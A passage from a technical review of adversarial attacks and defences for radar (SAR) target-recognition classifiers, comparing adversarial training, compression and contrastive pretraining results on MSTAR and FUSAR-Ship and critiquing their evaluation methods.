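The paper reports no certified radii, but the formula implies they would be small. Even if all 100 copies agree, the lower limit for p at 99.9% confidence is 0.933, so the radius at σ = 0.002 is at most 0.003. Changing every pixel by 0.001, the paper's smallest budget, gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.128, about 40 times that radius.

Brignac and colleagues' own defence replaces the noise with diffusion-generated views of the vehicle from other angles and takes a majority vote. It kept 94.18% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.005 and almost the same at smaller budgets. But they computed the attacks on the undefended classifier and left adaptive attacks to future work, so accuracy may have held steady only because no attack targeted the defence. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, summarises 2025 research in which diffusion-based filters for photographs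 failed once attackers computed the gradients correctly, even with majority voting.

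## Standard adversarial training on MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship

*Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (Goodwin, Brown and colleagues, 2018), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, was an early attempt to apply adversarial training to radar. It used simulated images rather than MSTAR. The team modelled 715 objects of four shapes (cylinders, cones, cylinders with a domed end, and hourglasses) and generated 1,000 SAR images of each, for a total of 715,000, about 260 times as many as MSTAR has for training. The objects' sizes varied at random, so the classifier could not use size to guess the shape.

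They compared three additions to ordinary training. The first made the network estimate the object's orientation as well as its shape. The second, similarity training, rewarded the network for giving similar internal features to images of the same class, size and orientation. The third was adversarial training with FGSM, applied to the received radar signal instead of the pixels. They perturbed the complex numbers that the radar records, formed an image from them, and trained the network on that image, so any change in the image was one that a change in the signal could cause.

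To measure robustness, they used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the nearest decision boundary as flat and steps towards it until the answer changes. The score is the average l2 size of the change divided by the l2 size of the image:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Change needed to fool the network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 2.01% ± 0.11 |
| Similarity | 92.1% | 2.04% ± 0.08 |
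| Adversarial | 87.1% | 2.13% ± 0.11 |
| Adversarial and similarity | 88.9% | 2.24% ± 0.26 |

Adversarial training gave the highest robustness, but the gains are about as large as the stated uncertainties. The training attack may have been too weak to produce larger gains, since it took only one small step. It also altered the signal, whereas DeepFool altered the finished image.

In a longer report on the same project, Goodwin and colleagues pointed out that gradient attacks spread slight changes across the whole signal. These changes may not match anything an opponent could add to a target, such as a bolt, a groove or an antenna. The researchers planned to design attacks against adversarially trained classifiers and to repeat their analysis on MSTAR.

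### ARMOR on MSTAR

Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, used PGD on measured radar images. They mainly wanted to fit robust classifiers onto field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), reconfigurable chips that can run on little power, for example aboard a small satellite. They first had to train robust classifiers, and those results are useful apart from the hardware work.

The training set was the 2,747 MSTAR chips of the standard ten-class task, and the test set was the other 2,425. During training, PGD took 10 steps of 2/255 within a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the test, it took 20 steps with the same step size and budget, using the defended network's gradients.

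The three networks differ greatly in size. Attn-CNN is a small network with attention, which gives more weight to the more useful features. AlexNet is an older network designed for photographs. Two-Stream was designed for SAR and processes local and wider patterns in parallel. The table shows their results on MSTAR and the ship dataset FUSAR-Ship before any compression.

| Network | Size | MSTAR clean | MSTAR robust | FUSAR-Ship clean | FUSAR-Ship robust |
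|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 1.96 MB | 97.57% | 75.71% | 54.52% | 42.36% |
| AlexNet | 228.12 MB | 92.29% | 75.42% | 44.96% | 39.04% |
| Two-Stream | 1.01 MB | 94.76% | 83.79% | 52.05% | 41.81% |

On MSTAR, the attack still fools the best of these networks on about one chip in six and the other two on about one in four. These results are much better than those of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. However, MSTAR is an easier task, with one centred vehicle per chip and nearly the same viewing conditions in training and testing. The perturbation budgets may also differ in effect, because Wickramasinghe and colleagues scale pixels from 0 to 1 but do not say whether they took logarithms first.

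Higher clean accuracy did not mean higher robust accuracy. Attn-CNN beats AlexNet by five points on clean chips, but the two are level under attack. Two-Stream, the smallest network, beats both by eight points under attack. Sampling error on 2,425 chips is too small to explain this gap, but each figure seems to come from a single training run, so some of the gap could be due to chance variation between runs.

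### The FUSAR-Ship results

Fudan University's *FUSAR-Ship Dataset version 1.0* (2020) contains over 5,000 ship chips from more than 100 scenes recorded by the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3. The labels come from the automatic identification system, which ships use to broadcast their identity and position by radio. Wickramasinghe and colleagues used five classes, with 500 images for training and 4,006 for testing.

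Robust accuracies of 39% to 42% may look respectable for five classes, since random guessing would score 20%. But the test set is probably very uneven. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) lists a five-class split of FUSAR-Ship with exactly the same totals. It has 100 training images per class, but the test set consists of 1,593 cargo ships, 1,507 ships of other types, 685 fishing vessels, 173 bulk carriers and 48 tankers. If ARMOR used this split, a program that answered "cargo" every time would be right on

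1,593 / 4,006 ≈ 39.8%

of the test images. No attack could lower that figure, because the program ignores the image. AlexNet's robust accuracy is slightly below this level, and the other two networks are only two or three points above it. The FUSAR-Ship figures are therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

The networks may not be giving every image the same label, and it is not obvious why training on a balanced set would bias them towards cargo ships. Results for each class would show whether this happened. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning*, warn that overall accuracy can mislead on such uneven data. A classifier could mislabel every tanker in this test set and lose only 1.2 points of overall accuracy. The average of the five per-class accuracies would be more informative, because a classifier that always gave the same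 answer would score only 20% on it.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the difficulty of the dataset, including its class imbalance. They give no results for networks trained without adversarial examples, so it is unclear how much adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

### Pruning and 8-bit weights

A robust classifier is of little use on a satellite if it is too large or slow to run there. Wickramasinghe and colleagues shrank theirs by pruning and quantisation.

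Each layer of these networks produces many channels, which are maps of where a learned pattern appears in the image. Pruning removes whole channels and leaves a narrower network. To choose a channel, the program estimates how much its removal would save in computation, time or memory (g) and how important it is to the classifier (S). The importance score is

S = | E[ (∂L/∂z) · z ] |

where z is the channel's output, L is the loss and E is the average over a batch of images. Removing the channel sets z to zero, and the product approximates how much the loss would then change. The program removes the channel with the highest ratio of g to S, so it prefers channels that save a lot and contribute little.

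The score uses unaltered images, so it does not measure robustness directly. After each removal, the program runs twenty-step PGD on a small evaluation set. It stops pruning once robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its original value, which for AlexNet would be from 75.4% to below about 71.7%. The pruned network then gets ten more passes of adversarial training.

Quantisation stores numbers less precisely. Each weight normally takes 32 bits, so using 8 bits cuts storage to a quarter. The 8-bit version stores each weight as one of 256 whole numbers and multiplies it by a scale factor that the whole layer shares. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, the permitted values are about 0.004 apart.

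These are the robust accuracies on MSTAR when the goal of pruning was to reduce computation:

| Network | Original | 8-bit only | Pruned only | Pruned and 8-bit | Reduction in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 75.71% | 75.33% | 74.06% | 73.77% | 3.6 times |
| AlexNet | 75.42% | 74.72% | 73.94% | 73.11% | 18.3 times |
| Two-Stream | 83.79% | 83.34% | 83.34% | 82.47% | 5.6 times |

Pruning reduced AlexNet from 228 MB to 50 MB, and 8-bit storage reduced it further to 12.5 MB. The smaller network needs about a third as many multiplications. Its robust accuracy fell by 2.3 points, while its clean accuracy rose from 92.29% to 92.41%. The other two networks lost 1.9 and 1.3 points of robust accuracy. Each loss is small enough that a different training run might reverse it, but all three networks became less robust, so compression probably does reduce robustness modestly.

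The loss of robustness depends on the goal of pruning. On a smaller FPGA, pruning Attn-CNN for speed cut the time per image from 17.38 to 3.33 milliseconds but lowered robust accuracy to 70.76%, a relative loss of 6.5%. This exceeds the 5% tolerance, which the program enforces only during pruning and on the evaluation set. Another version of Attn-CNN pruned for speed reached 77.61%, higher than the unpruned network, which may be because it had extra adversarial training after pruning. A fair comparison would give the unpruned network the same extra training.

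### Missing tests

Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested only with PGD, at one budget, and did not run AutoAttack. PGD alone is a weak final test because it can miss adversarial examples that other attacks find. They report no random restarts and describe PGD as starting from the unaltered image, so each chip would get only one attempt. A loss of about three points, like that of the Mądry model under AutoAttack, would leave the main MSTAR result intact, but only a test could show whether the loss would be that small.

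Rounding shatters gradients, and the paper does not explain how the test computed them for the 8-bit networks. If the attack used the full-precision versions instead, it was a transfer attack from closely related networks. Quantisation did not cause a sudden jump in robust accuracy, which would have been a sign of severe gradient masking, but this is only weak evidence against masking. The program also used twenty-step PGD to decide when to stop pruning, so the final networks may be somewhat more robust to that attack than to others.

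The perturbations are all digital, and none represents an object near the vehicle, a change to its surface or a false echo. The paper also includes no undefended networks for comparison, so it does not show how much of the 75% to 84% robust accuracy on MSTAR comes from adversarial training.

### Five networks with and without adversarial training

*Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained five networks normally, then continued training copies of them on PGD examples with a budget of only 1/255. It used the same numbers of MSTAR chips as ARMOR, but cropped them to 96 × 96 pixels and used two channels. The table shows accuracy on unaltered chips and under 50-step PGD at 1/255.

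| Network | Weights (millions) | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, PGD | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 0.39 | 98.93% | 26.31% | 98.23% | 84.08% |
| ResNet18 | 11.17 | 99.05% | 6.76% | 99.05% | 85.86% |
| VGG11 | 18.68 | 98.27% | 7.26% | 97.94% | 82.39% |
| VGG16 | 24.17 | 99.01% | 8.62% | 99.01% | 79.42% |
| ResNet101 | 42.5 | 97.07% | 27.67% | 96.90% | 71.29% |

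Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 44 to 79 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The attack had already reached its full effect on undefended networks by a perturbation size of 3/255. An undefended network would therefore probably have scored very low in ARMOR's test at 8/255, so most of ARMOR's robust accuracy on MSTAR is probably due to the training. Different pixel scaling could change the exact numbers but is very unlikely to reverse that conclusion.

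The largest network was the least robust after adversarial training, and one with a hundredth as many weights did far better. ARMOR's smallest network was its most robust. On photographs, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needed larger networks. Chen and colleagues suggest that large networks overfit small SAR datasets. Size doesn't fully explain the results, because ResNet18 did slightly better than the much smaller AConvNet.

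The protection did not extend far beyond the training budget, and at 3/255 the adversarially trained networks had lost almost all their robustness to PGD. ARMOR reports no results above its training budget of 8/255, so its networks might lose robustness just as quickly at 16/255 or 24/255.

Protection was also weaker under a different norm. PGD with an l2 limit of 0.3 reduced the adversarially trained networks' accuracy to between 51% and 62%. A change of 1/255 to every value in these two-channel chips has an l2 norm of about 0.53, so the l2 attack did more damage with a smaller total change. Unlike the training attack, it could concentrate the change on the pixels that mattered most.

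Chen and colleagues ran several attacks, and their results show how much PGD can miss. On MSTAR, no attack at 1/255 brought an adversarially trained network more than about half a point below its PGD figure. The gap was much larger on OpenSARShip, a set of images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, from which they took three classes of ship. There the fast minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, went further than PGD on every adversarially trained network:

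| Network | PGD | Fast minimum-norm |
|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 77.67% | 71.63% |
| VGG11 | 70.23% | 62.71% |
| VGG16 | 70.23% | 61.78% |
| ResNet18 | 71.86% | 64.88% |
| ResNet101 | 75.27% | 71.08% |

Testing with PGD alone would have overstated robustness by 4 to 8 points. This makes ARMOR's MSTAR figures more believable than its FUSAR-Ship figures, although the budgets and networks differ.

On OpenSARShip, adversarial training raised ResNet18's clean accuracy from 81.00% to 82.79% and ResNet101's from 82.32% to 82.79%. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the perturbations acting as extra training data. This is plausible, but both gains are within the sampling error of the 1,290-image test set.

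### Where the networks look

Chen and colleagues also examined which parts of an image influenced the network's classification. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's score for a class among the inputs according to their contributions, working backwards layer by layer. This produces a map of the pixels that counted for or against the class.

In their examples, the ordinary networks relied heavily on background and shadow, while the adversarially trained ones relied more on the target's strong scattering centres. For bulk carriers that both versions of VGG16 classified correctly, the ordinary version relied more on the surrounding sea and the adversarially trained one more on the ship. For a self-propelled gun and an armoured personnel carrier from MSTAR, the attack fooled only the ordinary networks, whose maps again showed reliance on background and shadow.

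Pixel scaling may be part of the reason. If pixel values are proportional to echo strength, the same perturbation budget changes faint ground by a far larger proportion than bright scattering centres. Adversarial training would then make the ground an unreliable clue and the bright points a reliable one, much like the weak and strong features in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues. The effect should be weaker with logarithmic pixels, but nobody seems to have tested this by training the same network on both scales.

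The maps are suggestive but cover only a handful of images. Chen and colleagues do not measure what share of the relevance falls on the target across the test set, and they caution that some misclassified images have normal-looking maps. Blanking out the vehicle, as Shaya did with an ordinary network, would be a more direct test. If an adversarially trained network depends on the vehicle, it should score well below Shaya's 73.3%.

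Both kinds of network also used only a few of the target's scattering centres, whereas radar specialists usually consider the whole arrangement. A classifier that depends on a few bright points may resist faint changes to every pixel but still be vulnerable to an extra bright point. Peng and colleagues found that a PGD-trained network could not withstand simulated reflectors that add such points.

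## Contrastive pretraining with adversarial examples

Standard adversarial training needs a label for every image, because its attack raises the loss on the true class. Contrastive pretraining does part of the training on unlabelled images. The network first learns to produce similar representations for different versions of the same image, and learns to classify images afterwards. If one of those versions is an adversarial example, the network may also learn to ignore adversarial changes.

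Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, were the first to build adversarial training into pretraining without labels. On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy by up to 3.83 points and clean accuracy by 1.3 points over adversarial training alone. Two groups have since tried contrastive versions of the idea on MSTAR, and both report better results than ordinary adversarial training, but their test procedures make the size of the improvement quite uncertain.

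### How contrastive learning works

An encoder is a network without its final classification layer. It turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. SimCLR, a well-known contrastive method for photographs, makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping, flipping or changing the colours. Two copies of the same image form a positive pair, and copies of different images form negative pairs. For a copy with vector z, a partner z⁺ and the other vectors z⁻ in the batch, the loss is

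−log( exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(z, z⁻)/τ) ] )

where s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

A batch of eight chips gives 16 copies, each with one partner and 14 negatives. If τ = 0.5 and a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each negative, its loss is 1.34. If an attacker, without using a label, alters the copy so that its similarity to its partner also falls to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.71.

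Negative pairs cause a problem on a dataset with only ten classes. If the eight chips are drawn evenly from all ten classes, there is about a 52% chance that at least one of the other seven shows the same type of vehicle as a given chip. The loss then pushes apart two images of the same class, such as two T72s. The BYOL method avoids this by using no negative pairs. Another remedy is to use the labels, so that the loss pulls all images of a class together.

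### RoCL and ACL on photographs

Contrastive learning does not by itself make a network robust. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) attacked a SimCLR network on CIFAR-10 with white-box PGD at 8/255, and its accuracy fell from 91.25% to 0.63%. The accuracy of a version that used class labels in the contrastive loss fell to 0.08%.

Kim and colleagues' method, robust contrastive learning (RoCL), runs PGD on the contrastive loss. The attack looks for a permitted change to an image that makes the encoder confuse it with another, and the network then trains with the adversarial copy as an additional partner for the original. To get a classifier, they froze the encoder and trained a single layer on top with clean labelled images. This classifier had 83.71% clean and 40.27% robust accuracy, compared with 81.63% and 44.50% for ordinary adversarial training.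 When they trained the last layer on adversarial examples instead, robust accuracy rose to 47.69%.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, introduced a variant called ACL. Its best version makes four copies of each image, two clean and two adversarial, and computes one contrastive loss for each pair. It also keeps separate batch normalisation settings for clean and adversarial images, because batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network according to their typical mean and spread, which differ between the two. After this pretraining, training the whole network with TRADES gave 82.19% clean and 52.82% robust accuracy, compared with 79.90% and 49.36% for TRADES from a random start.

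Freezing the encoder and training only the last layer on clean images gave a robust accuracy of 30.31% with the adversarial normalisation settings and 0.20% with the clean ones, although the encoder's other weights were the same. Robustness from pretraining can therefore depend on normalisation settings that later training on clean data might change.

### UACL step by step

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition*, brought these methods to radar and added their own, unsupervised adversarial contrastive learning (UACL). Like BYOL, it uses two networks and no negative pairs. The online network consists of an encoder (a ResNet18 without its last layer) and two small add-on networks, a projector and a predictor. The target network has only an encoder and a projector.

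1. The program draws eight unlabelled chips and makes a randomly altered copy of each by cropping, flipping, colour distortion and blurring. The target network turns each copy into a vector of 256 numbers.
2. The online network does the same with the original chip. PGD then changes the chip, within the budget, to push the two vectors apart.
3. Holding the changed chip fixed, the program adjusts the online network's weights θ to bring the vectors back together.
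4. It moves the target network's weights ξ slightly towards the online ones: ξ ← 0.99ξ + 0.01θ.

The loss in steps 2 and 3 is the squared distance between the vectors u and v after scaling both to length 1:

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

The loss is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 4 when they point in opposite directions. A network could bring it to zero by giving every chip the same vector, which would be useless. In BYOL, the predictor and the slow-moving target network prevent this in practice.

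Xu and colleagues apply random alterations only to the clean copy, because they expect that altering the chip before attacking it would weaken the robustness the model learns. They report that dropping negative pairs also saves time. On one graphics card, 200 passes through MSTAR took about 17.5 hours with UACL, 25 with RoCL and 29 with ACL.

After UACL pretraining, the developer keeps only the encoder, adds a classification layer and trains the whole network on clean labelled chips. This stage includes no adversarial examples, so its loss does not reward robustness. Kim and colleagues froze the encoder when they trained on clean images, and Jiang and colleagues used adversarial examples when they retrained the whole network. UACL has neither safeguard. Its normalisation settings also adapt to clean chips, which is a concern given ACL's 0.20%, though the two cases are not identical.

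### Results on MSTAR

Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 in eleven ways on the 2,747 MSTAR training chips. "Fast" is a quicker form of adversarial training that uses a one-step attack from a random starting point. The combined defences apply TRADES or fast adversarial training to the finished UACL classifier. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD from the AutoAttack ensemble.

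| Training | Clean | PGD 8/255 | PGD 16/255 | APGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.65% | 2.02% | 1.86% | 2.02% | 14.85% |
| SimCLR | 99.38% | 22.93% | 2.27% | 19.34% | 93.57% |
| BYOL | 99.51% | 29.15% | 4.99% | 26.93% | 97.20% |
| Adversarial training | 86.23% | 79.13% | 69.98% | 79.84% | 84.91% |
| TRADES | 90.85% | 80.87% | 66.02% | 81.98% | 89.24% |
| Fast | 86.02% | 84.41% | 82.06% | 83.26% | 83.67% |
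| RoCL | 92.43% | 80.73% | 65.40% | 76.29% | 90.38% |
| ACL | 95.34% | 74.43% | 51.88% | 59.98% | 80.62% |
| UACL | 95.09% | 80.92% | 60.74% | 76.33% | 93.20% |
| UACL + TRADES | 90.02% | 87.88% | 84.91% | 87.92% | 89.65% |
| UACL + fast | 96.99% | 95.38% | 92.16% | 95.55% | 96.82% |

Compared with the standard network, UACL lowers clean accuracy by 2.56 points and raises accuracy under PGD at 8/255 by 78.90 points. Its lead over TRADES under PGD, which Xu and colleagues also point to, is 0.05 points, or about one chip in 2,425, and each method's accuracy has a stated spread of more than 0.8 points. TRADES leads by 5.65 points under APGD and by 5.28 points under PGD at 16/255.

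UACL's advantage on clean chips is larger, at about 4 points over TRADES and 9 over adversarial training. But the adversarial training baseline may have been poorly tuned. Its clean accuracy was 86.23%, while the three networks that Wickramasinghe and colleagues also trained with PGD at 8/255 on MSTAR reached 92% to 98%. The two teams used different networks and may have scaled the pixels differently, so the gap suggests poor tuning but doesn't prove it.

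UACL combined with fast adversarial training has the best figures of all the defences, with clean accuracy 11 points higher than fast adversarial training alone. On photographs, ACL pretraining followed by TRADES gained only 2.3 points of clean accuracy and 3.5 points of robust accuracy over TRADES alone. A benefit on MSTAR is therefore plausible, but one this large needs confirmation.

### Attacks on the undefended network

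Xu and colleagues write that they crafted all adversarial examples "to attack the standard classifier", which was the undefended ResNet18. Every figure for a defended network in the table therefore comes from a transfer attack, even when the method, such as PGD, normally counts as white-box.

The results show how well these networks would withstand attacks developed on an ordinary ResNet18 trained on the same data. If the opponent has the defended network itself, the results give only an upper limit on its robustness and cannot establish which defence is best.

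This kind of defence can be much more accurate under transfer attacks than under white-box attacks. Kim and colleagues tested RoCL both ways on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy was 77.33% on examples made on a TRADES network, 66.76% on examples made on an adversarially trained network, and 40.27% under white-box PGD. RoCL's 80.73% accuracy on MSTAR might drop similarly under a white-box attack.

The table contains evidence that the transferred examples were weak. BYOL was trained without adversarial examples, yet it scores 97.20% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, higher than any of the defended networks. This is probably because the attack looks for the smallest change that fools the standard network, so its examples lie just beyond that network's decision boundary and mostly do not cross BYOL's. BYOL also keeps 93.24% accuracy under PGD with an l2 limit of 0.5, almost the same as UACL's 93.36%.

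Under PGD at 8/255, BYOL scores 27 points higher than the standard network, so about a third of UACL's 78.90-point gain doesn't require adversarial training. UACL beats BYOL by 52 points on the same altered chips, so pretraining on adversarial examples probably changed how the network responds to them. It is unknown how much of this lead would survive a white-box attack.

The results on ships look even stranger. Xu and colleagues used four classes from FUSAR-Ship, with 334 training images and 86 test images, so each test image is worth 1.16 percentage points. Ordinary adversarial training scored 60.47% (52 images) on clean data, under all nine attacks and under PGD at twice the budget. Fast adversarial training got one more image right under PGD than on clean data. A properly run white-box attack should not raise accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged if no change helps.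 Transferred examples can raise it by chance.

Pretraining without adversarial examples improved accuracy on clean ship images. SimCLR and BYOL both scored 80.23%, compared with 69.77% for the standard network. The difference is nine images, but it fits the expectation that contrastive learning helps most when labels are few.

### Training with 10% of the labels

Xu and colleagues tested that expectation more directly by repeating the MSTAR experiment with 10% of the labelled data, or about 27 chips per class. They used PGD attacks at two budgets.

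| Training | Clean | PGD 8/255 | PGD 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.15% | 2.02% | 2.02% |
| Adversarial training | 42.76% | 42.64% | 42.72% |
| Fast | 41.24% | 40.99% | 41.03% |
| TRADES | 40.87% | 37.77% | 37.90% |
| ACL | 68.20% | 47.90% | 45.18% |
| RoCL | 63.42% | 62.02% | 61.77% |
| UACL | 64.45% | 62.35% | 61.28% |

All three contrastive methods beat all three forms of adversarial training, both on clean chips and under attack. UACL leads ordinary adversarial training by about 20 points under PGD, far more than sampling error could explain. However, its clean accuracy here is 12.7 points below the standard network's, compared with 2.56 points below when all the labels were used.

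Part of the lead may come from unequal amounts of training. Xu and colleagues used batches of 16 chips and 100 passes for all supervised training, which comes to about 17,000 weight updates with the full dataset but only about 1,700 with a tenth of it. The contrastive methods had already had 200 passes of pretraining. Adversarial training tends to need more updates than ordinary training, so the network that reached 42.76% accuracy may not have finished learning. The paper does not specify whether pretraining used the other 90% of the chips without their labels. If it did, that advantage would be legitimate, because the method is designed to use unlabelled data.

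At 16/255, UACL surprisingly scores 61.28% with a tenth of the labels and 60.74% with all of them, even though the extra labels raise its clean accuracy by more than 30 points. A longer final stage on clean chips may have removed some of the robustness gained in pretraining, or it may have made the network more like the standard one, so that adversarial examples made on the standard network transferred better. White-box attacks at several points during the final stage could distinguish between these explanations.

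Experiments on photographs give better evidence that the approach helps when labels are scarce. With labels for only 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, Jiang and colleagues pretrained a model with ACL, trained it briefly on the labelled images, and used it to guess labels for the rest. They then ran adversarial training on the whole set. This gave 75.66% clean and 50.67% robust accuracy, compared with 41.88% and 30.46% for a similar procedure without pretraining. Pretraining helped mainly by making the guessed labels more accurate, with 86.73% correct compared with 37.67% without it. Applied to MSTAR, the same procedure would use about 275 labelled chips and guess labels for the other 2,472. Its final stage would include adversarial examples, unlike UACL's.

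### FACTUAL

In *FACTUAL*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) criticize UACL and its predecessors for ignoring class labels during pretraining and for training on changes that nobody could make to a real radar scene. FACTUAL uses the labels and two kinds of adversarial example. The first comes from ordinary PGD over the whole image, with seven steps and a budget of 8/255. The second comes from the on-target scatterer attack, which adds three simulated reflectors within the vehicle's part of the image and adjusts them over ten steps.

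Wang and colleagues cut 27,000 training patches of 88 × 88 pixels from the MSTAR chips, about 2,700 per class. Each patch appears in three versions (clean, with PGD and with added reflectors), for a total of 81,000 images. The encoder is a ResNet50. For an image i with feature vector fᵢ, the contrastive loss is

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) · Σ over p in P(i) of log( exp(fᵢ · fₚ/τ) / Σ over a ≠ i of exp(fᵢ · fₐ/τ) )

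where P(i) contains every other image of the same class, whether clean or altered. Minimising the loss draws together a clean T72, a T72 under PGD and a T72 with added reflectors, and pushes all of them away from the other nine classes. The developer then adds a linear classification layer and trains the full network on all three kinds of image. This final stage differs from UACL's, which uses clean chips only.

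FACTUAL scored 99.7% on unaltered test images, compared with 99.6% for a ResNet50 with standard training. On test images altered by either attack, FACTUAL scored 94.4% and the standard network scored 44.5%. Under PGD alone, FACTUAL scored 89.6%.

Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy on the scatterer images separately, but it can be estimated from their other figures. Their 96.1% accuracy over all test images is close to the (99.7 + 2 × 94.4)/3 ≈ 96.2% expected from equal numbers of clean, PGD and scatterer images. If the numbers were equal, accuracy on the scatterer images was 2 × 94.4 − 89.6 = 99.2%, nearly the same as on clean ones. The combined 94.4% therefore makes FACTUAL look better than its 89.6% on PGD images alone would. For the standard network, the same calculation gives an overall accuracy of 62.9%, but the paper reports 73.4%, so at least one of that network's figures may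 be wrong.

The paper does not state which network the test attacks targeted. The 89.6% is a strong white-box result under seven-step PGD if they targeted FACTUAL itself, but another transfer result if they targeted the standard network. For training, Wang and colleagues describe a fixed set of 81,000 images, and the loss they minimise contains no inner maximum, which suggests that they computed the adversarial examples once instead of attacking the current weights at every step. A network trained that way can learn to recognise the particular changes it has seen and remain vulnerable to new ones, a weakness that testing with the same two attacks would not reveal.

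### A comparison with copied figures

Wang and colleagues copied the results for earlier methods from the 2021 study rather than rerunning those methods. Some of the copied figures are wrong. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

| Method | In the FACTUAL paper | In the 2021 MSTAR results |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 60.47% / 60.47% | 86.23% / 79.13% |
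| RoCL | 92.43% / 80.73% | 92.43% / 80.73% |
| ACL | 95.34% / 34.43% | 95.34% / 74.43% |
| UACL | 95.09% / 80.92% | 95.09% / 80.92% |
| TRADES | left out | 90.85% / 80.87% |
| UACL + fast | left out | 96.99% / 95.38% |
| FACTUAL | 99.7% / 89.6% | |

The 60.47% clean accuracy for adversarial training is almost certainly the FUSAR-Ship result rather than the MSTAR one. The clean and PGD figures both match those for FUSAR-Ship exactly, and Xu and colleagues give 86.23% for MSTAR in both their text and their tables. Adversarial training's MSTAR accuracy is 26 points higher on clean chips and 19 points higher under PGD.

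ACL's 34.43% comes from the MSTAR results of Xu and colleagues, who give the figure as 34.43% in one table and 74.43% in two others. The higher figure must be right, or nearly so, because the same network scores 51.88% at twice the budget and 59.98% under APGD. The FACTUAL paper repeats what appears to be a misprint, so it shows a gap of 60.9 points between ACL's clean and PGD accuracy instead of 20.9.

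With these corrections, two of the paper's claims fail. Wang and colleagues say that FACTUAL has a smaller gap between clean and robust accuracy than the earlier methods, at 10.1 points, but the gap is 7.1 points for ordinary adversarial training and 1.6 for UACL with fast adversarial training. (A small gap is a poor measure of quality anyway, since a classifier that gives every image the same answer has no gap.) Wang and colleagues also say that FACTUAL outperforms the previous best methods on both clean and altered images. It does on clean images, but UACL with fast adversarial training scores 5.8 points higher under PGD. That combination is also the closest match to FACTUAL, because both use labels and adversarial examples in their last stage.

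Even the correct figures do not support a ranking. Wang and colleagues write that they follow "exactly the same settings" as the 2021 study, but they trained a ResNet50 on 27,000 small patches. Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet18, which has about half as many weights, on 2,747 full chips. The networks under attack may also have differed. FACTUAL's lead of 8.7 points over UACL could come from the labels, the larger network, the patches, the adversarial examples in the last stage or an easier test. To show that the labels matter, Wang and colleagues would need to train the same network on the same patches without them, but they report no such experiment. They also report no experiment without the simulated reflectors, and none with ordinary adversarial training of the same ResNet50.

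### Later work

The closest white-box results for comparison come from Wickramasinghe and colleagues, two of whom, Ye and Prasanna, also worked on FACTUAL. Their networks kept 75% to 84% accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255 after ordinary adversarial training without contrastive pretraining. UACL's 80.92% falls within that range even though it comes from an easier test, so there is no good evidence yet that UACL improves on well-tuned adversarial training when all the labels are available. FACTUAL's 89.6% would be an improvement if it proved to be a white-box figure.

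Later research has mostly pursued contrastive pretraining and adversarial robustness separately. *General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification* (2025) uses contrastive pretraining to carry features from one radar sensor to another, and its classifier beats a ResNet34 when labelled examples are few. It reports gains in clean accuracy but not in resistance to attack. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) defends against attacks with filtering instead of contrastive pretraining, and reports over 90% accuracy on MSTAR under weak perturbations and over 60% under stronger ones.

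No white-box retest of UACL or FACTUAL seems to have been published, though one would not be difficult to run. Both methods end with an ordinary residual network, with no filter, detector or random step in front of it, so PGD and AutoAttack would work on either without modification. Xu and colleagues have also released their code.

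## Small datasets and training on simulated radar images

Most of the MSTAR classifiers described so far were trained on 232 to 299 chips of each vehicle. That is enough for a clean accuracy of about 99%, but robustness generally takes more examples. A shortage of data is also hard to notice on MSTAR, because its test chips closely resemble its training chips. Some researchers therefore train on simulated images, and they use adversarial training to help the classifier tolerate the simulator's errors rather than to defend it against an attacker.

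### Why robust learning needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved the claim in its title for a simple kind of data. Each image has d pixels and belongs to one of two classes, whose average images are a pattern θ and its negative, −θ. The pattern has a strength of about 1 per pixel, and each image is its class average plus independent Gaussian noise. Even if the noise is several times stronger than the pattern, a single labelled example can be enough for an error below 1%. The classifier uses that example as a template and checks whether a new image is closer to it or to its negative.

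An attacker who can shift every pixel by ε changes the requirement. The template method then needs a number of examples proportional to

ε² × √d

and with fewer than roughly ε²√d / log d examples, no learning method does much better than guessing.

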